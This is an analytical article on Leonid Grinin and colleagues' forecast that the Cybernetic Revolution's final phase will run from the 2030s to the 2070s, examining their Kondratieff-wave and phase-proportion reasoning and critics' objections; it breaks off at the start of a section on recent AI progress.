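# Leonid Grinin's forecasts for the Cybernetic Revolution: a final phase from the 2030s to the 2070s

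## What does Grinin forecast, and for when?

Leonid Grinin, a Russian philosopher of history and futurologist, holds that humanity is living through the third great revolution in how it produces things. He calls it the Cybernetic Revolution and dates its beginning to the 1950s. He forecasts that its final phase will start in the 2030s or 2040s and end around the 2070s. During those decades, he expects systems that run with little or no human control to spread through industry, medicine, farming and administration.

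Grinin, born in 1958, works at HSE University in Moscow and at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences, where he heads a centre for "big history" and forecasting. He came to forecasting through periodisation, the problem of how to divide human history into stages. His two co-authors on the forecast are Anton Grinin, a biologist by training who works at Lomonosov Moscow State University, and Andrey Korotayev of HSE University, who has searched statistics on world output for long economic cycles. The three set out the forecast in *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2017). Some later versions have fewer authors, and Anton Grinin wrote the most recent one alone.

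### Waves and revolutions

Grinin's forecast combines a theory of his own with an older theory, that of Kondratieff waves, or K-waves. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff argued that the world economy alternates between decades of faster growth (the upswing) and decades of slower growth (the downswing). A full cycle takes some 50 to 60 years. Other economists had already noticed such swings, but he was the first to study them systematically. He also observed that important inventions are concentrated in downswings, but industry adopts them on a large scale only when the next upswing begins. In 1939 the economist Joseph Schumpeter developed this observation into a theory that innovations arrive in clusters. Later writers concluded that every wave has its own "technological paradigm", a group of leading technologies that grow up together.

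Grinin and two colleagues assign cotton textiles to the first K-wave, which began in the 1780s; railways, coal and steel to the second; electricity, chemicals and heavy engineering to the third; cars, synthetic materials and electronics to the fourth; and microelectronics and personal computers to the fifth, which they date from the 1980s to about 2020. They expect the next paradigm, the sixth, to consist of seven fields, abbreviated as MANBRIC: medical, additive (3D printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies, with medicine in the lead. They acknowledge that most mainstream economists deny that K-waves exist.

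Grinin's own theory covers a far longer stretch of time. It divides human history into four "production principles", his term for very large stages in the development of the world's productive forces: hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, trade-industrial and scientific-cybernetic. The last three each open with a "production revolution" (the Agrarian, the Industrial and the Cybernetic). In *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History*, Grinin (2007) required such a revolution to transform the whole economy, bring new and widely available resources into use, and raise the productivity of labour or land by orders of magnitude.

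In Grinin's theory, every production revolution passes through the same three phases. In the initial phase, a new kind of production appears in a few places. In the long modernisation phase, people spread and improve the new methods but add little that is fundamentally new. In the final phase, a second burst of innovation brings the new kind of production to maturity.

The Industrial Revolution illustrates this pattern. Grinin thinks it took about four centuries, of which textbooks usually count only the last hundred years. Its initial phase, in the 15th and 16th centuries, brought advances in shipping, water-powered machinery, and workshops that divided labour among specialists. During the modernisation phase, in the 17th and early 18th centuries, these methods spread and a complex industrial sector took shape. The final phase, from 1730 to the 1830s, brought machine production and steam.

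The authors compare the present to the period before the steam engine in the Industrial Revolution, and think the Cybernetic Revolution's equivalent of that engine has yet to arrive. The initial phase of the Cybernetic Revolution brought automation, synthetic materials and electronic computing. The modernisation phase has spread computers, the internet and mobile phones to billions of people. The revolution's name also depends on the forecast, because the authors think the essence of a production revolution shows clearly only in its final phase. In 2007 Grinin still called it the "Information-Scientific Revolution". He and Anton Grinin later chose "Cybernetic", after the science of control and feedback, because of what they expected the final phase to bring.

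### Self-regulating systems

Grinin and colleagues expect "self-regulating systems", which they define as systems that respond "in a pre-programmed and intelligent way" to feedback from their surroundings and need little or no human input. Their examples already exist and include artificial satellites, pilotless aircraft, car navigators, medical ventilators and artificial hearts that select a mode of operation and detect an emergency, self-driving cars, and programs that buy and sell shares thousands of times a day.

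Grinin and Grinin (2015), in *Cybernetic Revolution and Forthcoming Technological Transformations*, distinguished self-regulating systems from things that are merely "smart". A pillow that retains the shape of a head and sunglasses that darken in bright light have only a narrow range of reactions. A navigation device qualifies as self-regulating because it can find a way from any starting point, choosing from a practically unlimited number of routes.

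Leonid and Anton Grinin (2022) later made the definition stricter, adding in *Будущие технологии XXI столетия* ("Future technologies of the 21st century") that the systems must make complex decisions on their own. But the examples have not narrowed. In *Борьба за новый мировой порядок в технологическом и военно-технологическом аспектах* ("The struggle for a new world order in its technological and military-technological aspects"), Anton Grinin (2025) counts even a cash machine as a low-level example, though he concedes that many existing systems still involve people too much to be fully self-managing.

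Self-regulating systems, defined this broadly, already exist, so their existence alone cannot mark the start of the final phase. The forecast is about how many there will be, how complex and independent they will become, and where they will be used. Most of today's examples are machines or software. In the final phase the authors expect a great many in biology, medicine, agriculture and environmental protection. Anton Grinin writes that their number, complexity and autonomy will rise by an order of magnitude, a phrase that in Russian, as in English, often just means "a lot". He and Leonid Grinin also expect "socio-technical" systems that would handle dealings between citizens and the state, such as checks, permits and the allocation of benefits. Automatic traffic enforcement is an early form. Both men warn that such systems could give the authorities close control over people's behaviour.

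Because of this breadth, Grinin and colleagues treat artificial intelligence (AI) as only one kind of self-regulating system. Others they mention include organisms engineered to neutralise pollution, an artificial immune system built from artificial antibodies, genetic techniques that control a bodily process, and laboratory-grown organs fitted with biosensors. Leonid and Anton Grinin compare AI to the electric motor, which is part of a great many machines but not the whole of any of them.

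### The published dates

Grinin's chronology of the phases goes back at least to a 2006 paper, which Grinin and colleagues cite for the details. In 2007 Grinin used his periodisation to forecast the coming decades, and wrote that the revolution's second burst of innovation "may start within a few decades". Grinin and Grinin (2013), in *Global Technological Transformations*, put the start of the final stage in the 2030s and 2040s. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process* (Grinin and Grinin 2015) added an end date. The table shows the forecast from 2013 through the 2017 and 2022 articles, the three authors' 2024 book, and Anton Grinin's 2025 chapter. "Implied" marks a date that follows from the start of the next phase.

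| Year | Authors | Modernisation phase ends | Final phase starts | Final phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Grinin and Grinin | 2030s or 2040s (implied) | 2030s or 2040s | Forecasts run to the 2060s |
| 2015 | Grinin and Grinin | Late 2020s or 2030s | 2030s or 2040s | 2070s |
| 2017 | Grinin and colleagues | 2030s | 2030s or 2040s | 2060s or 2070s |
| 2022 | Leonid and Anton Grinin | Already over (abstract); 2020s (main text) | 2030s | 2070s |
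| 2024 | Book by all three authors | 2030s (implied) | 2030s | 2070s |
| 2025 | Anton Grinin | 2030s (main text); 2020s (diagram) | 2030s, "quite possibly" 2040s | 2070s |

The outer limits have hardly changed. Every version in the table places the final phase between 2030 and the end of the 2070s. The wider versions allow it to start at any point over twenty years. The 2017 article has an even wider range for the end, since its detailed chronology allows the final phase to finish as early as 2055.

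Leonid and Anton Grinin have been less consistent about whether the modernisation phase is over. In the abstract of their 2022 article, they wrote that the Cybernetic Revolution had completed it, but in the main text they wrote that it was still coming to an end. The stronger wording appears in both the Russian and the English abstract, so it is not a translation error, and they repeated it the following year in the summary of an English chapter, Grinin and Grinin (2023), *Technologies*. It fits awkwardly with their scheme, in which each phase begins where the last one ends. If modernisation was over by 2022 and the final phase begins in the 2030s, the years between belong to neither. By 2025 Anton Grinin had gone back to calling the modernisation phase close to completion.

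A possible start in the 2040s also appears in only some of the forecasts. The three authors treated it as a separate scenario in 2017, the 2022 article left it out, and Anton Grinin restored it in 2025. World events explain some of these changes. In 2022 the two Grinins thought that the COVID-19 pandemic had probably brought the final phase closer by speeding up medicine and biotechnology. In 2025 Anton Grinin still believed that, but added that a prolonged war or recession might delay the start. He argued that war speeds up particular inventions, but that secrecy and high cost keep them from spreading into the civilian economy. Satellites, for example, took decades to reach civilian use.

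For the final phase to start, Grinin argues, there would have to be a working sector of the economy based on the new technologies, not just impressive inventions. The sector could be fairly small, but it would have to grow quickly and carry its methods into other industries until a new technological paradigm formed. That paradigm would then keep expanding for at least two more decades.

Grinin and his colleagues moved some dates later with less notice. In 2017 they expected the first steps towards a new generation of medicine that can correct or modify human biology in the 2030s or 2040s, with common use two or three decades later. In 2022 and 2025 they put the first steps in the 2040s. They expect 3D printing to spread widely in the 2040s and 2050s, and nanotechnology to take off no earlier than the 2050s.

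The publications also differ on past dates. The 2017 article dates the start of the modernisation phase to the mid-1990s, the 2022 article to the 1980s and the 2025 chapter to around 1990. These differences matter because the authors infer the length of future phases from the proportions of past ones.

### After the 2070s

The scientific-cybernetic production principle would continue after the revolution ends, because a production principle has six phases in Grinin's scheme and the revolution takes up only the first three. Grinin and colleagues expect the principle to enter its fourth phase, "maturity and expansion", in the 2070s and 2080s, as self-regulating systems reach the industries and regions that still lack them. The principle becomes completely dominant in the fifth phase, and elements of the next production principle begin to appear in the sixth. They expect the sequence to end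 between 2090 and 2115, but label the durations hypothetical.

Leonid and Anton Grinin expect the faster technical progress of the final phase to last until about the 2080s, then slow towards the end of the century as populations age. They argue that ageing first creates demand for new medicine but would later hold innovation back, because older societies are more conservative.

K-waves may fade over the same period. The three authors expected in 2017 that the sixth wave would begin in the 2020s and last until the 2060s or 2070s. Its upswing would merge with the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution and be longer and stronger than the fifth wave's, while its downswing would be milder than most. A seventh wave would then be faint or not occur. One reason they give is that the phases of the production principle are getting shorter, so half a K-wave would now last longer than one phase. Another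 is that a revolution in regulation should improve management of the world economy and make long swings easier to smooth out.

That outcome depends on when the final phase begins. If it does not begin until the 2040s, Grinin and colleagues expect the sixth wave's upswing to be weaker, because it would end before the new technologies arrive. The revolution would then unfold during the sixth downswing and the upswing after it, and a seventh wave, perhaps a long and powerful one, would become highly possible.

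## How are the dates worked out?

Grinin and colleagues base their forecast of a breakthrough around the 2030s mainly on the relative length of the phases in earlier stages of history and on the timing of Kondratieff waves. They also explain why they think the breakthrough has not happened yet. In later work they fit a curve to technical change over the past 40,000 years and use it to look ahead to the 22nd century.

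### Phase lengths

Grinin and his co-authors date the six phases of each production principle by changes in how people produced things. The craft-agrarian principle, for example, starts with early farming, around 8000 BCE. Its modernisation phase lasts until about 3000 BCE, by which time Egypt had a unified state and fairly advanced irrigation. The table shows the phase lengths, in years, that Grinin and colleagues published in 2017.

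| Production principle | Dates | 1. Initial | 2. Modernisation | 3. Final | 4. Maturity | 5. Dominance | 6. Preparatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 38,000–8000 BCE | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Craft-agrarian | 8000 BCE–1430 CE | 2,700 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Trade-industrial | 1430–1955 | 170 | 130 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Scientific-cybernetic | 1955–2090 or 2115 | 40–45 | 35–40 | 25–30 | 15–20 | 10–15 | 10 |

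Grinin and Grinin published these figures before the 2017 article, in *The Sixth Kondratieff Wave and the Cybernetic Revolution* (2014). Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev left them unchanged in *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging* (2023).

The phases get shorter within each production principle, and each principle is far shorter than the one before. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) argue that the proportions nevertheless stay roughly the same, and they calculate 19 ratios to show this. The initial phase took up 33% of the hunter-gatherer principle, 29% of the craft-agrarian and 32% of the trade-industrial. The first three phases together took up 77%, 69% and 76%. Other ratios vary more. The final phase was 1.67 times as long as the maturity phase in both the hunter-gatherer and trade-industrial principles,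 but only 1.15 times as long in the craft-agrarian. Grinin and his colleagues still think that so much consistency "cannot be accidental".

Proportions alone cannot give a date, because the principles do not shrink at a steady rate. The craft-agrarian principle lasted about a third as long as the hunter-gatherer one, but the trade-industrial principle only about an eighteenth as long as the craft-agrarian. A forecast therefore has to be based on the length of a completed phase of the present principle. The only completed phase is the initial one, which the authors date from 1955 to 1995 or 2000.

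The following calculation uses only the authors' figures but is not their own. In the three earlier principles, the modernisation phase averaged 0.81 of the length of the initial phase, and the final phase averaged 0.55. If the initial phase of the Cybernetic Revolution ended in 1995, it lasted 40 years, so the modernisation phase should last about 32 years and the final phase about 22, from 2027 to 2049. If the initial phase ended in 2000, the same ratios give a final phase from 2036 to 2061.

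The method therefore puts the start of the final phase in the late 2020s or the 2030s. The authors' own dates are somewhat later, at 2030 to 2055 in the shorter version and 2040 to 2070 in the longer. They allow 35 to 40 years for the modernisation phase and 25 to 30 for the final phase. Both are longer, relative to the initial phase, than in any earlier production principle.

The 2070s, the latest end date in the 2017 article, are later than the proportions imply. A final phase from the 2030s to the 2070s would be about as long as the initial phase, whereas in earlier production principles it was between half and three-fifths as long.

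In 2007 Grinin cautioned that in a theory this broad, figures and coefficients "cannot prove too much by themselves", especially when they include ancient periods with very approximate dates. He put more weight on whether a theory explains the facts better than its rivals do. In 2022 he and his colleagues added that they had rounded many of the early dates up or down to suit the calculation.

### Matching the waves to the phases

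Grinin and colleagues also use K-waves, whose existence many economists doubt, as a separate way to estimate the timing. They expect the next technological paradigm to come with the sixth wave, and they rely on other researchers for when that wave starts. Several of those researchers put the start in the 2020s or 2030s. Grinin and colleagues think a paradigm forms only after its wave has begun, so they expect the new one to become noticeable around the 2030s.

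The authors first connect the waves with the phases by comparing them over the industrial era. Between 1760 and the middle of the 20th century they count three and a half waves and three and a half phases of the trade-industrial principle, or about one wave per phase. Individual waves and phases line up less closely. The maturity phase, from 1830 to 1890, includes the second wave and the end of the first, while the third wave spans two phases. The authors do not consider the overall match a coincidence, because they think industry developed through the same large innovations that shape the waves.

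They consider the match even closer for the Cybernetic Revolution, and set it out as follows.

| Phase of the Cybernetic Revolution | Kondratieff waves |
|---|---|
| Initial, 1955–1995 | Fourth wave, 1947 to 1982 or 1991; upswing of the fifth, to 2007 |
| Modernisation, 1995 to the 2030s or 2040s | Downswing of the fifth wave, 2007 to the 2020s; first part of the sixth wave's upswing, from 2020 |
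| Final, 2030s or 2040s to 2055–2070 | Last part of the sixth wave's upswing, to the 2050s; its downswing, to the 2060s or 2070s |

The boundaries are approximate. For example, the fifth wave's upswing appears beside the initial phase, although the upswing continued for twelve years after that phase ended.

The authors infer from this match how strong each wave should be. When a production revolution begins, many new inventions arrive together with older ones that industry has not yet fully used. These inventions reinforce one another and quickly raise the economy's technical level, so an upswing during such a period should be stronger than usual. The authors' example is the fourth wave, whose upswing, from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, fell in the initial phase of the Cybernetic Revolution. The world economy grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than in the upswings of the third and fifth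 waves, and the downswing that followed was unusually short.

They base their forecast of a strong sixth upswing on the same reasoning. The fourth wave is not a clear-cut case, however, because they attribute the start of its upswing to post-war reconstruction, which could also account for some of the rapid growth.

Since the final phase begins no earlier than the 2030s, the authors have to explain how the sixth wave could begin in the 2020s without it. They argue that new technologies never directly set off an upswing, and that a new paradigm instead helps sustain growth that is already under way. They link the start of the second wave to gold discoveries in California and Australia, the third to rising wheat prices, and the fifth to oil price shocks and to economic reforms in Britain and the United States. For the sixth wave, they suggest the first push could come from rapid growth in tropical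 Africa, the Islamic world or parts of Latin America, or from new financial technologies. They thought the 2020s might resemble the 1980s, with neither a recession nor a real upswing.

Leo Nefiodow, a long-wave theorist, also expects health to be the leading field of the sixth wave, but he believes the wave began in the late 1990s, which would make the 2020s a downswing. In 2023 Grinin and colleagues replied that the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the COVID-19 pandemic and the fall in trade caused by sanctions did not look like parts of an upswing. They thought the fifth wave's downswing would probably last until the end of the 2020s, although their table still gave 2020 as the start of the sixth wave.

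There is less disagreement about the breakthrough itself. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017), in *The MANBRIC-Technologies in the Forthcoming Technological Revolution*, considered their final phase compatible with what others call the "Fourth Industrial Revolution".

### The pause in innovation

Many people expected the 1990s and 2000s to bring inventions as revolutionary as the computer. In Grinin and colleagues' account, the fifth wave instead relied on improvements to existing digital electronics and the rapid growth of finance. Low-carbon energy developed but still supplied only a small share of the world's energy. Some researchers concluded that technical progress had been slowing since the 1970s, and the economist Viktor Polterovich wrote of a "technological pause".

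Grinin and colleagues agree that there has been a pause, but think others have not explained it well enough. They see it as partly normal for a modernisation phase, which produces few fundamental inventions. They also argue that the world was not ready for another breakthrough. Rich countries cannot keep pulling ahead of poor ones, and an economy cannot keep developing faster than political institutions without severe strain. A new technology with uses throughout the economy would have widened both gaps. Businesses also need suitable laws and institutions before they can use a basic invention widely.

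Poorer countries therefore have to catch up and political institutions have to adapt before the next breakthrough. The authors think international economic institutions may be the hardest to change, because reform depends on the political will of the leading powers. They expect such reform to come mainly under pressure from economic depression and worsening foreign relations.

For this reason they forecast a difficult period before the breakthrough. In 2017 they thought that growth in poorer countries could slow by about 2020–2025, adding to international tension. They expected "serious and painful changes" over the next 10 to 15 years. They call this process the "reconfiguration" of the World System, meaning the world's societies as one interconnected whole.

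The authors expect the pause to be over by the 2030s. Poorer countries would have narrowed the gap, and a much larger global middle class could pay for better health care. The population would also be older. The authors cite United Nations projections of about a billion people aged 65 or over by 2030, and almost four times as many people over 80 by 2050 as in the mid-2010s. Governments would want people to work longer, while pension funds and health budgets would provide money for investment. For these reasons, they expect the breakthrough to start in medicine.

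Ageing is the only one of these conditions with reasonably firm dates. The authors do not specify how far poorer countries must catch up or how much institutions must change. Their argument can explain a delay, but they have to return to the phases and the waves to date its end.

### A curve of acceleration

In the 2022 chapter, Grinin and colleagues use the same chronology to measure the speed of technological change. They treat the start of each phase as a major technological shift and calculate the number of shifts per year as one divided by the length of the phase in years. A phase of 10,000 years gives a rate of 0.0001, and a phase of 100 years gives 0.01. They took this method from Alexander Panov, who had used it to measure the pace of evolution since the beginning of life.

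Plotted over 40,000 years, the rate follows a hyperbola, a curve that rises slowly for a long time and then very steeply. The general equation is:

rate = C / (t* − t)

Here t is the year, and C and t* are constants chosen to fit the data. Whenever the rate doubles, it increases four times as fast. The rate would become infinite in the year t*, which the authors call the "singularity". They take this to mean that the pattern has to change before then.

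In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted almost the same equation to the growth of world population and got a singularity on 13 November 2026, but population followed their curve for only a few more years.

Grinin and colleagues fitted their own curve twice. Using only phases that were already complete, they obtained:

rate = 1.55 / (2018 − t)

The date of 2018 was close to the singularities of 2027 and 2029 derived from lists of evolutionary turning points by Panov and by the futurists Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil. The authors took this as a sign that their mathematics was sound, though they noted that the lists share many of the same technological breakthroughs, so the agreement is not very surprising. By their account, the slowdown in recent decades had already brought progress below this curve.

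They then added four phases from their forecast, running from 1995 to 2080, and obtained:

rate = 3.32 / (2106 − t)

The later singularity follows from the forecast, so it is not separate evidence for it. Both curves fit their data closely, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The second equation also gives a simple estimate of how long a phase should last, which is the number of years from its start to 2106, divided by 3.32. This gives about 23 years for a phase starting in 2030, compared with 25 in the authors' table, and about 113 years for one starting in 1730, compared with 100. The estimates are less accurate for the distant past. The estimate for the last hunter-gatherer phase is about 3,500 years, more than twice the 1,500 in the table.

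The measure counts changes of phase, not inventions, so it can produce odd results. For example, the 35-year modernisation phase has a slightly higher rate than the 40-year initial phase before it, even though the authors believe technical progress slowed in the 1990s.

Grinin and colleagues expect progress to return to the hyperbola for some decades in the final phase. The slowdown at the end of the century would then last beyond 2106. Part of the reason is demographic. The economist Michael Kremer argued that a larger population produces more inventions because it contains more potential inventors. Grinin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between Kremer's estimates of world population and their own measure of technological speed. The United Nations expects population growth to have largely stopped in most countries by 2100, which would remove this source of acceleration.

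An ageing population would add to the effect. The authors point to Japan, where older people prefer saving to spending and the economy has grown slowly for decades. They think other countries may follow and eventually adopt an economic model that does not depend on ever-rising consumption. They find it hard to predict whether technical progress could speed up again in the 22nd century, at least in its first half.

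## Does the reasoning support the dates?

### The evidence for Kondratieff waves

Grinin's forecast depends on K-waves being real and regular enough to extend into the future. Most mainstream economists reject both ideas. Grinin and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to their 2017 article, citing a well-known textbook by N. Gregory Mankiw with a section headed "Economic Fluctuations are Irregular and Unpredictable". They also list studies that looked for K-waves and found none. Two examined world production, and several others examined the output of individual countries using spectral analysis, which breaks a fluctuating series into regular cycles of different lengths.

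The footnote contrasts these results with a spectral analysis of world GDP by Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel. Grinin and colleagues report that this analysis found K-waves "at a generally quite acceptable 5% level", meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong at most one time in 20.

The original paper, Korotayev and Tsirel's *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (2010), shows how much that figure depends on how the data are treated. They used annual growth rates from 1871 to 2007. In the unaltered series they found a cycle of 52 or 53 years, but it was statistically insignificant and barely stood out from the other fluctuations. Smoothing over the two world wars made no difference. They then replaced every growth rate from 1914 to 1946 with a constant, because the extreme swings of those years could hide a longer pattern. This brought the cycle's significance to 6–7%,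 still short of the usual 5% threshold. It passed, at 4–5%, only when they combined it with a 17-year cycle, which they took to be part of the same wave because it was a third as long.

Without the 33 replaced years, the series contains 104 years of real data, or two cycles of 52 years. The full series covers fewer than three. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves*, which applies a different technique to prices and world GDP, notes that critics question the existence of long waves because there are too few observations for a rigorous spectral test.

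Korotayev and Tsirel also made a simpler comparison, of average growth in upswings and downswings, which favours K-waves. World growth averaged 2.6% a year in the upswing of 1895–1913, 1.5% in the downswing of 1914–1946, 4.8% in the upswing of 1947–1973 and 3.1% in the downswing of 1974–1991. The alternation remained when they moved the boundaries between periods. But two world wars and a depression, followed by reconstruction, could explain the largest of these contrasts without any regular cycle.

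Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2023) reply to the studies that found no waves in individual countries. In *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, they argue that developing countries now generate the waves, while a long decline in growth hides them in rich ones. They found waves in rich countries between 1961 and 2014 after subtracting this decline and averaging what remained over nine years. Kondratieff used the same technique, and critics objected that it was unclear what the subtracted trend represented. The period they studied is also only about as long as one K-wave.

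The reply also leaves some negative results unexplained. Korotayev and colleagues think that rich countries generated the waves until incomes began to converge in the late 1980s, so K-waves should be visible in those countries' output before then. The economist Rainer Metz reported K-waves in the output of eight European countries from 1850 to 1979, but later withdrew the finding.

Theodore Modis, a physicist sympathetic to the idea of K-waves, looked for them in physical quantities rather than in money. Modis (2024), in *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle*, found that a regular 56-year wave accounted for 39% of the variation in United States energy use around its long-term trend, and 51% of the variation in world energy use per person. He made similar comparisons for bank failures, murders, hurricanes, sunspots and other things. On average, a regular wave explained about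 a third of the pattern.

Modis compared 25,000 random series with the sunspot record to see how easily chance could produce such matches. About 2.5% had a correlation of at least 0.45, not far below the average of 0.58 in his own graphs. He expected chance matches to be more common in series with only two or three cycles. Modis still found the graphs visually compelling, but judged the confidence levels "poor by scientific standards".

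He also thought the cycle might be fading, because American energy use has not followed it since 1990. Grinin and colleagues expect K-waves to fade too, but only after the sixth wave, which their forecast depends on.

### Rival dates for the sixth wave

Researchers who accept K-waves disagree about when the sixth one begins. Leo Nefiodow dates it to the late 1990s. Korotayev and Tsirel could not decide whether the 2008 financial crisis had started the fifth wave's downswing or only interrupted its upswing. If the crisis was only an interruption, they projected that growth would pick up again in 2011 or 2012 and peak in 2018–2020, so the fifth wave's downswing and the sixth wave would both come later.

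*Global Economic Dynamics of the Forthcoming Years. A Forecast* (Akaev and Korotayev, 2016) dates the sixth upswing to 2018–2040 in its main text and 2018–2050 in its abstract. Korotayev also co-wrote the 2017 article, which has an upswing from 2020 to the 2050s, so the two forecasts disagree even though they share an author. Akaev and Korotayev thought rich countries could enter a recession in the second half of 2017, but no general recession came until the pandemic in 2020.

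If the upswing does end in 2040, a final phase starting in the early 2030s would overlap with it for less than a decade, and one starting in the 2040s would miss it altogether. Grinin's second scenario, in which the sixth upswing is weaker and a strong seventh wave may follow, would then fit the dates better than his main one.

An earlier wave could also mean an earlier breakthrough. Grinin and colleagues expect a new technological paradigm to become noticeable about a decade after its wave begins. That would be the late 2020s if the wave began in 2018, or before 2010 if it began when Nefiodow says it did.

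The wave could equally start late. In 2017 the authors cited researchers who expected it to begin in the 2020s or 2030s. By 2025 Anton Grinin was citing the late 2020s or 2030s, but he still expected the paradigm to become noticeable in the 2030s. If the wave began in the mid-2030s, the same delay would put the paradigm in the 2040s. K-wave theory is therefore compatible with a breakthrough at almost any time from the late 2020s to the 2040s, even without considering Nefiodow's date.

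### Sensitivity of the phase lengths

The other main argument for the dates is based on the relative lengths of phases in only three earlier production principles. Grinin and his co-authors drew the boundaries themselves and rounded many of the early dates.

Different phase boundaries can change the forecast considerably. The 2017 article contains two chronologies of the Agrarian Revolution. The one used for the proportions gives the initial phase 2,700 years and the modernisation phase 2,300. Another table gives them 3,000 and 3,500 years, which makes modernisation the longer of the two. If the initial phase of the Cybernetic Revolution lasted from 1955 to 1995, the final phase would start in 2029 under the first set of proportions and in 2042 under the second.

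The date chosen for the end of the current revolution's initial phase matters at least as much. The earlier calculation from average proportions used 1995 and 2000 as end dates, and the table adds two more.

| Initial phase ends | Length of initial phase | Final phase starts | Final phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30 years | 2009 | 2026 |
| 1990 | 35 years | 2018 | 2037 |
| 1995 | 40 years | 2027 | 2049 |
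| 2000 | 45 years | 2036 | 2061 |

Moving the end of the initial phase by five years moves the start of the final phase by about nine. The authors' texts give dates for the end of the initial phase that differ by more than five years. The 2017 article uses 1995 or 2000, while *Борьба за новый мировой порядок в технологическом и военно-технологическом аспектах* gives the 1980s in the main text and the 1990s in a diagram.

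If the phase did end in the 1980s, the average proportions would put the start of the final phase before 2020. Anton Grinin still places it in the 2030s or 2040s. The authors can explain a longer modernisation phase by saying that poorer countries and political institutions need time to catch up, but the date then depends more on that explanation than on the proportions.

Phases may also no longer be getting shorter. Korotayev and colleagues write that historical development has been slowing down since the early 1970s, and criticise scholars who still believe in constant acceleration. But in his work with the Grinins, Korotayev treats the slowdown in technology as temporary. If the slowdown proves lasting, the proportions of earlier, faster-changing periods would be a poor guide to the length of the next phase.

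### Agreement between the two theories

Anton Grinin argues in the 2025 chapter that the forecast of a turning point in the 2030s is "more relevant" because two theories support it. Such agreement is good evidence when each theory's date is independent of the other's.

The two theories have separate origins. Kondratieff described his waves decades before Grinin divided history into production principles, and other researchers have dated the sixth wave without using Grinin's phases.

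Grinin and colleagues then adjusted the theories to fit together. They revised the list of leading industries in each K-wave to take account of the production principles. Their count of three and a half waves and three and a half phases in the industrial era also involved choices. It begins in 1760, partway through a phase that started in 1730, and includes half of a "zero" wave before the first one Kondratieff identified.

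The expected phase lengths also became more flexible. In the main chronology, the modernisation phase of the Cybernetic Revolution lasts 35–40 years and the final phase 25–30. In the table that matches these phases to K-waves, the ranges are 35–50 and 25–40 years.

Both theories also draw on the same industrial history. Steam power, electricity and computers help define the phases in one and the technological paradigms of the waves in the other, so their timing should be somewhat similar. Each theory allows a range of about two decades or more, so their agreement on the 2030s adds only modest support.

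### Poorer countries and the income gap

The authors expect a delay partly because they think poorer countries have to catch up before another breakthrough can begin. World Bank data support the claim that these countries have been catching up. Korotayev and colleagues, whose figures end in 2014, found that income per person began to grow faster in developing countries than in rich ones in the 1990s, and that the difference increased after 2000.

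Faster growth in poor countries narrows the relative income gap, but the gap in money can still widen. If average income is $40,000 in a rich country and $5,000 in a poor one, 2% growth adds $800 in the rich country, while 5% growth adds $250 in the poor one. Grinin and colleagues do not specify which gap has to close.

They also expected growth in poorer countries to slow by about 2020–2025. Growth was already slowing when they made this forecast, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in Akaev and Korotayev's paper. Developing economies' growth fell every year, from 7.5% in 2010 to 4.0% in 2015. They grew 4.4 percentage points faster than rich economies in 2010, but only 2 points faster in 2015. China and India still grew by about 7% in 2015, so the other developing economies must have averaged less than 4%.

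The IMF expected growth in developing economies to recover to 5.3% by 2020. Growth fell that year because of the pandemic, but the pandemic also caused a recession in rich countries, so the fall is weak evidence for the authors' reasoning. The figures for 2010–2015 cannot show whether the slowdown continued through 2025.

The premise is difficult to test because the authors' account fits both fast and slow growth. Fast growth helps poorer countries catch up, while slow growth contributes to the crisis that they say forces countries to reform their institutions. Korotayev and colleagues expect growth in developing countries to begin a long-term decline with the sixth wave, which could slow their catching up just when the breakthrough is due.

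History also gives little reason to think that a breakthrough must wait for the gap to narrow. Korotayev and colleagues describe how industrialisation in Europe and the United States opened a large income gap with the rest of the world, known as the "Great Divergence", which kept growing until the early 1970s. The final phase of the Industrial Revolution therefore helped to create the gap, and the Cybernetic Revolution began while the gap was still growing. Grinin and colleagues reply that it cannot grow indefinitely. Even if they are right, we cannot infer from this when the next breakthrough should happen.

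### Reviews of the 2024 book

Two scholars have reviewed the three authors' 2024 book in the journal *Social Evolution & History*. Grinin has long been one of the journal's editors, and its publisher, Uchitel, also published a 2016 book by the two Grinins on the Cybernetic Revolution. The reviews are therefore not wholly independent, although one is partly critical.

In *The Cybernetic Revolution* (2026), Antony Harper of Benedictine University in the United States mostly summarises the book chapter by chapter. He accepts that the ratios show a stable pattern and allow "tentative but reasonable forecasts", but he does not test the dates. He also writes that the phases all last about the same time, whereas in the theory their proportions are similar and their durations shrink from thousands of years to decades.

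Andrea Komlosy of the University of Vienna is more sceptical. In *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?*, Komlosy (2025) praises the book's precision and scope but is not convinced that the Cybernetic Revolution must proceed as predicted. She wants more attention to the limits of supposedly self-improving systems, to unintended consequences and to public resistance. She warns that theories on this scale can lose sight of individual people and events.

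Komlosy's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. She agrees with the authors that it sped up the adoption of digital and medical technologies, but points out that it also provoked a mass movement against surveillance and the collection of personal data. Her claim that governments and the media "constructed" the health crisis is highly contentious, but her point about resistance does not depend on it. If enough people reject systems that monitor their health or behaviour, the technology could be ready in the 2030s but not spread until much later.

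## Has AI overtaken the timetable?

By December 2026, AI could do much that Leonid and Anton Grinin had thought distant two years earlier. They date the start of the final phase by changes in production, not by what the best machines can do, so these advances do not settle whether it has begun.

### What would count as a start

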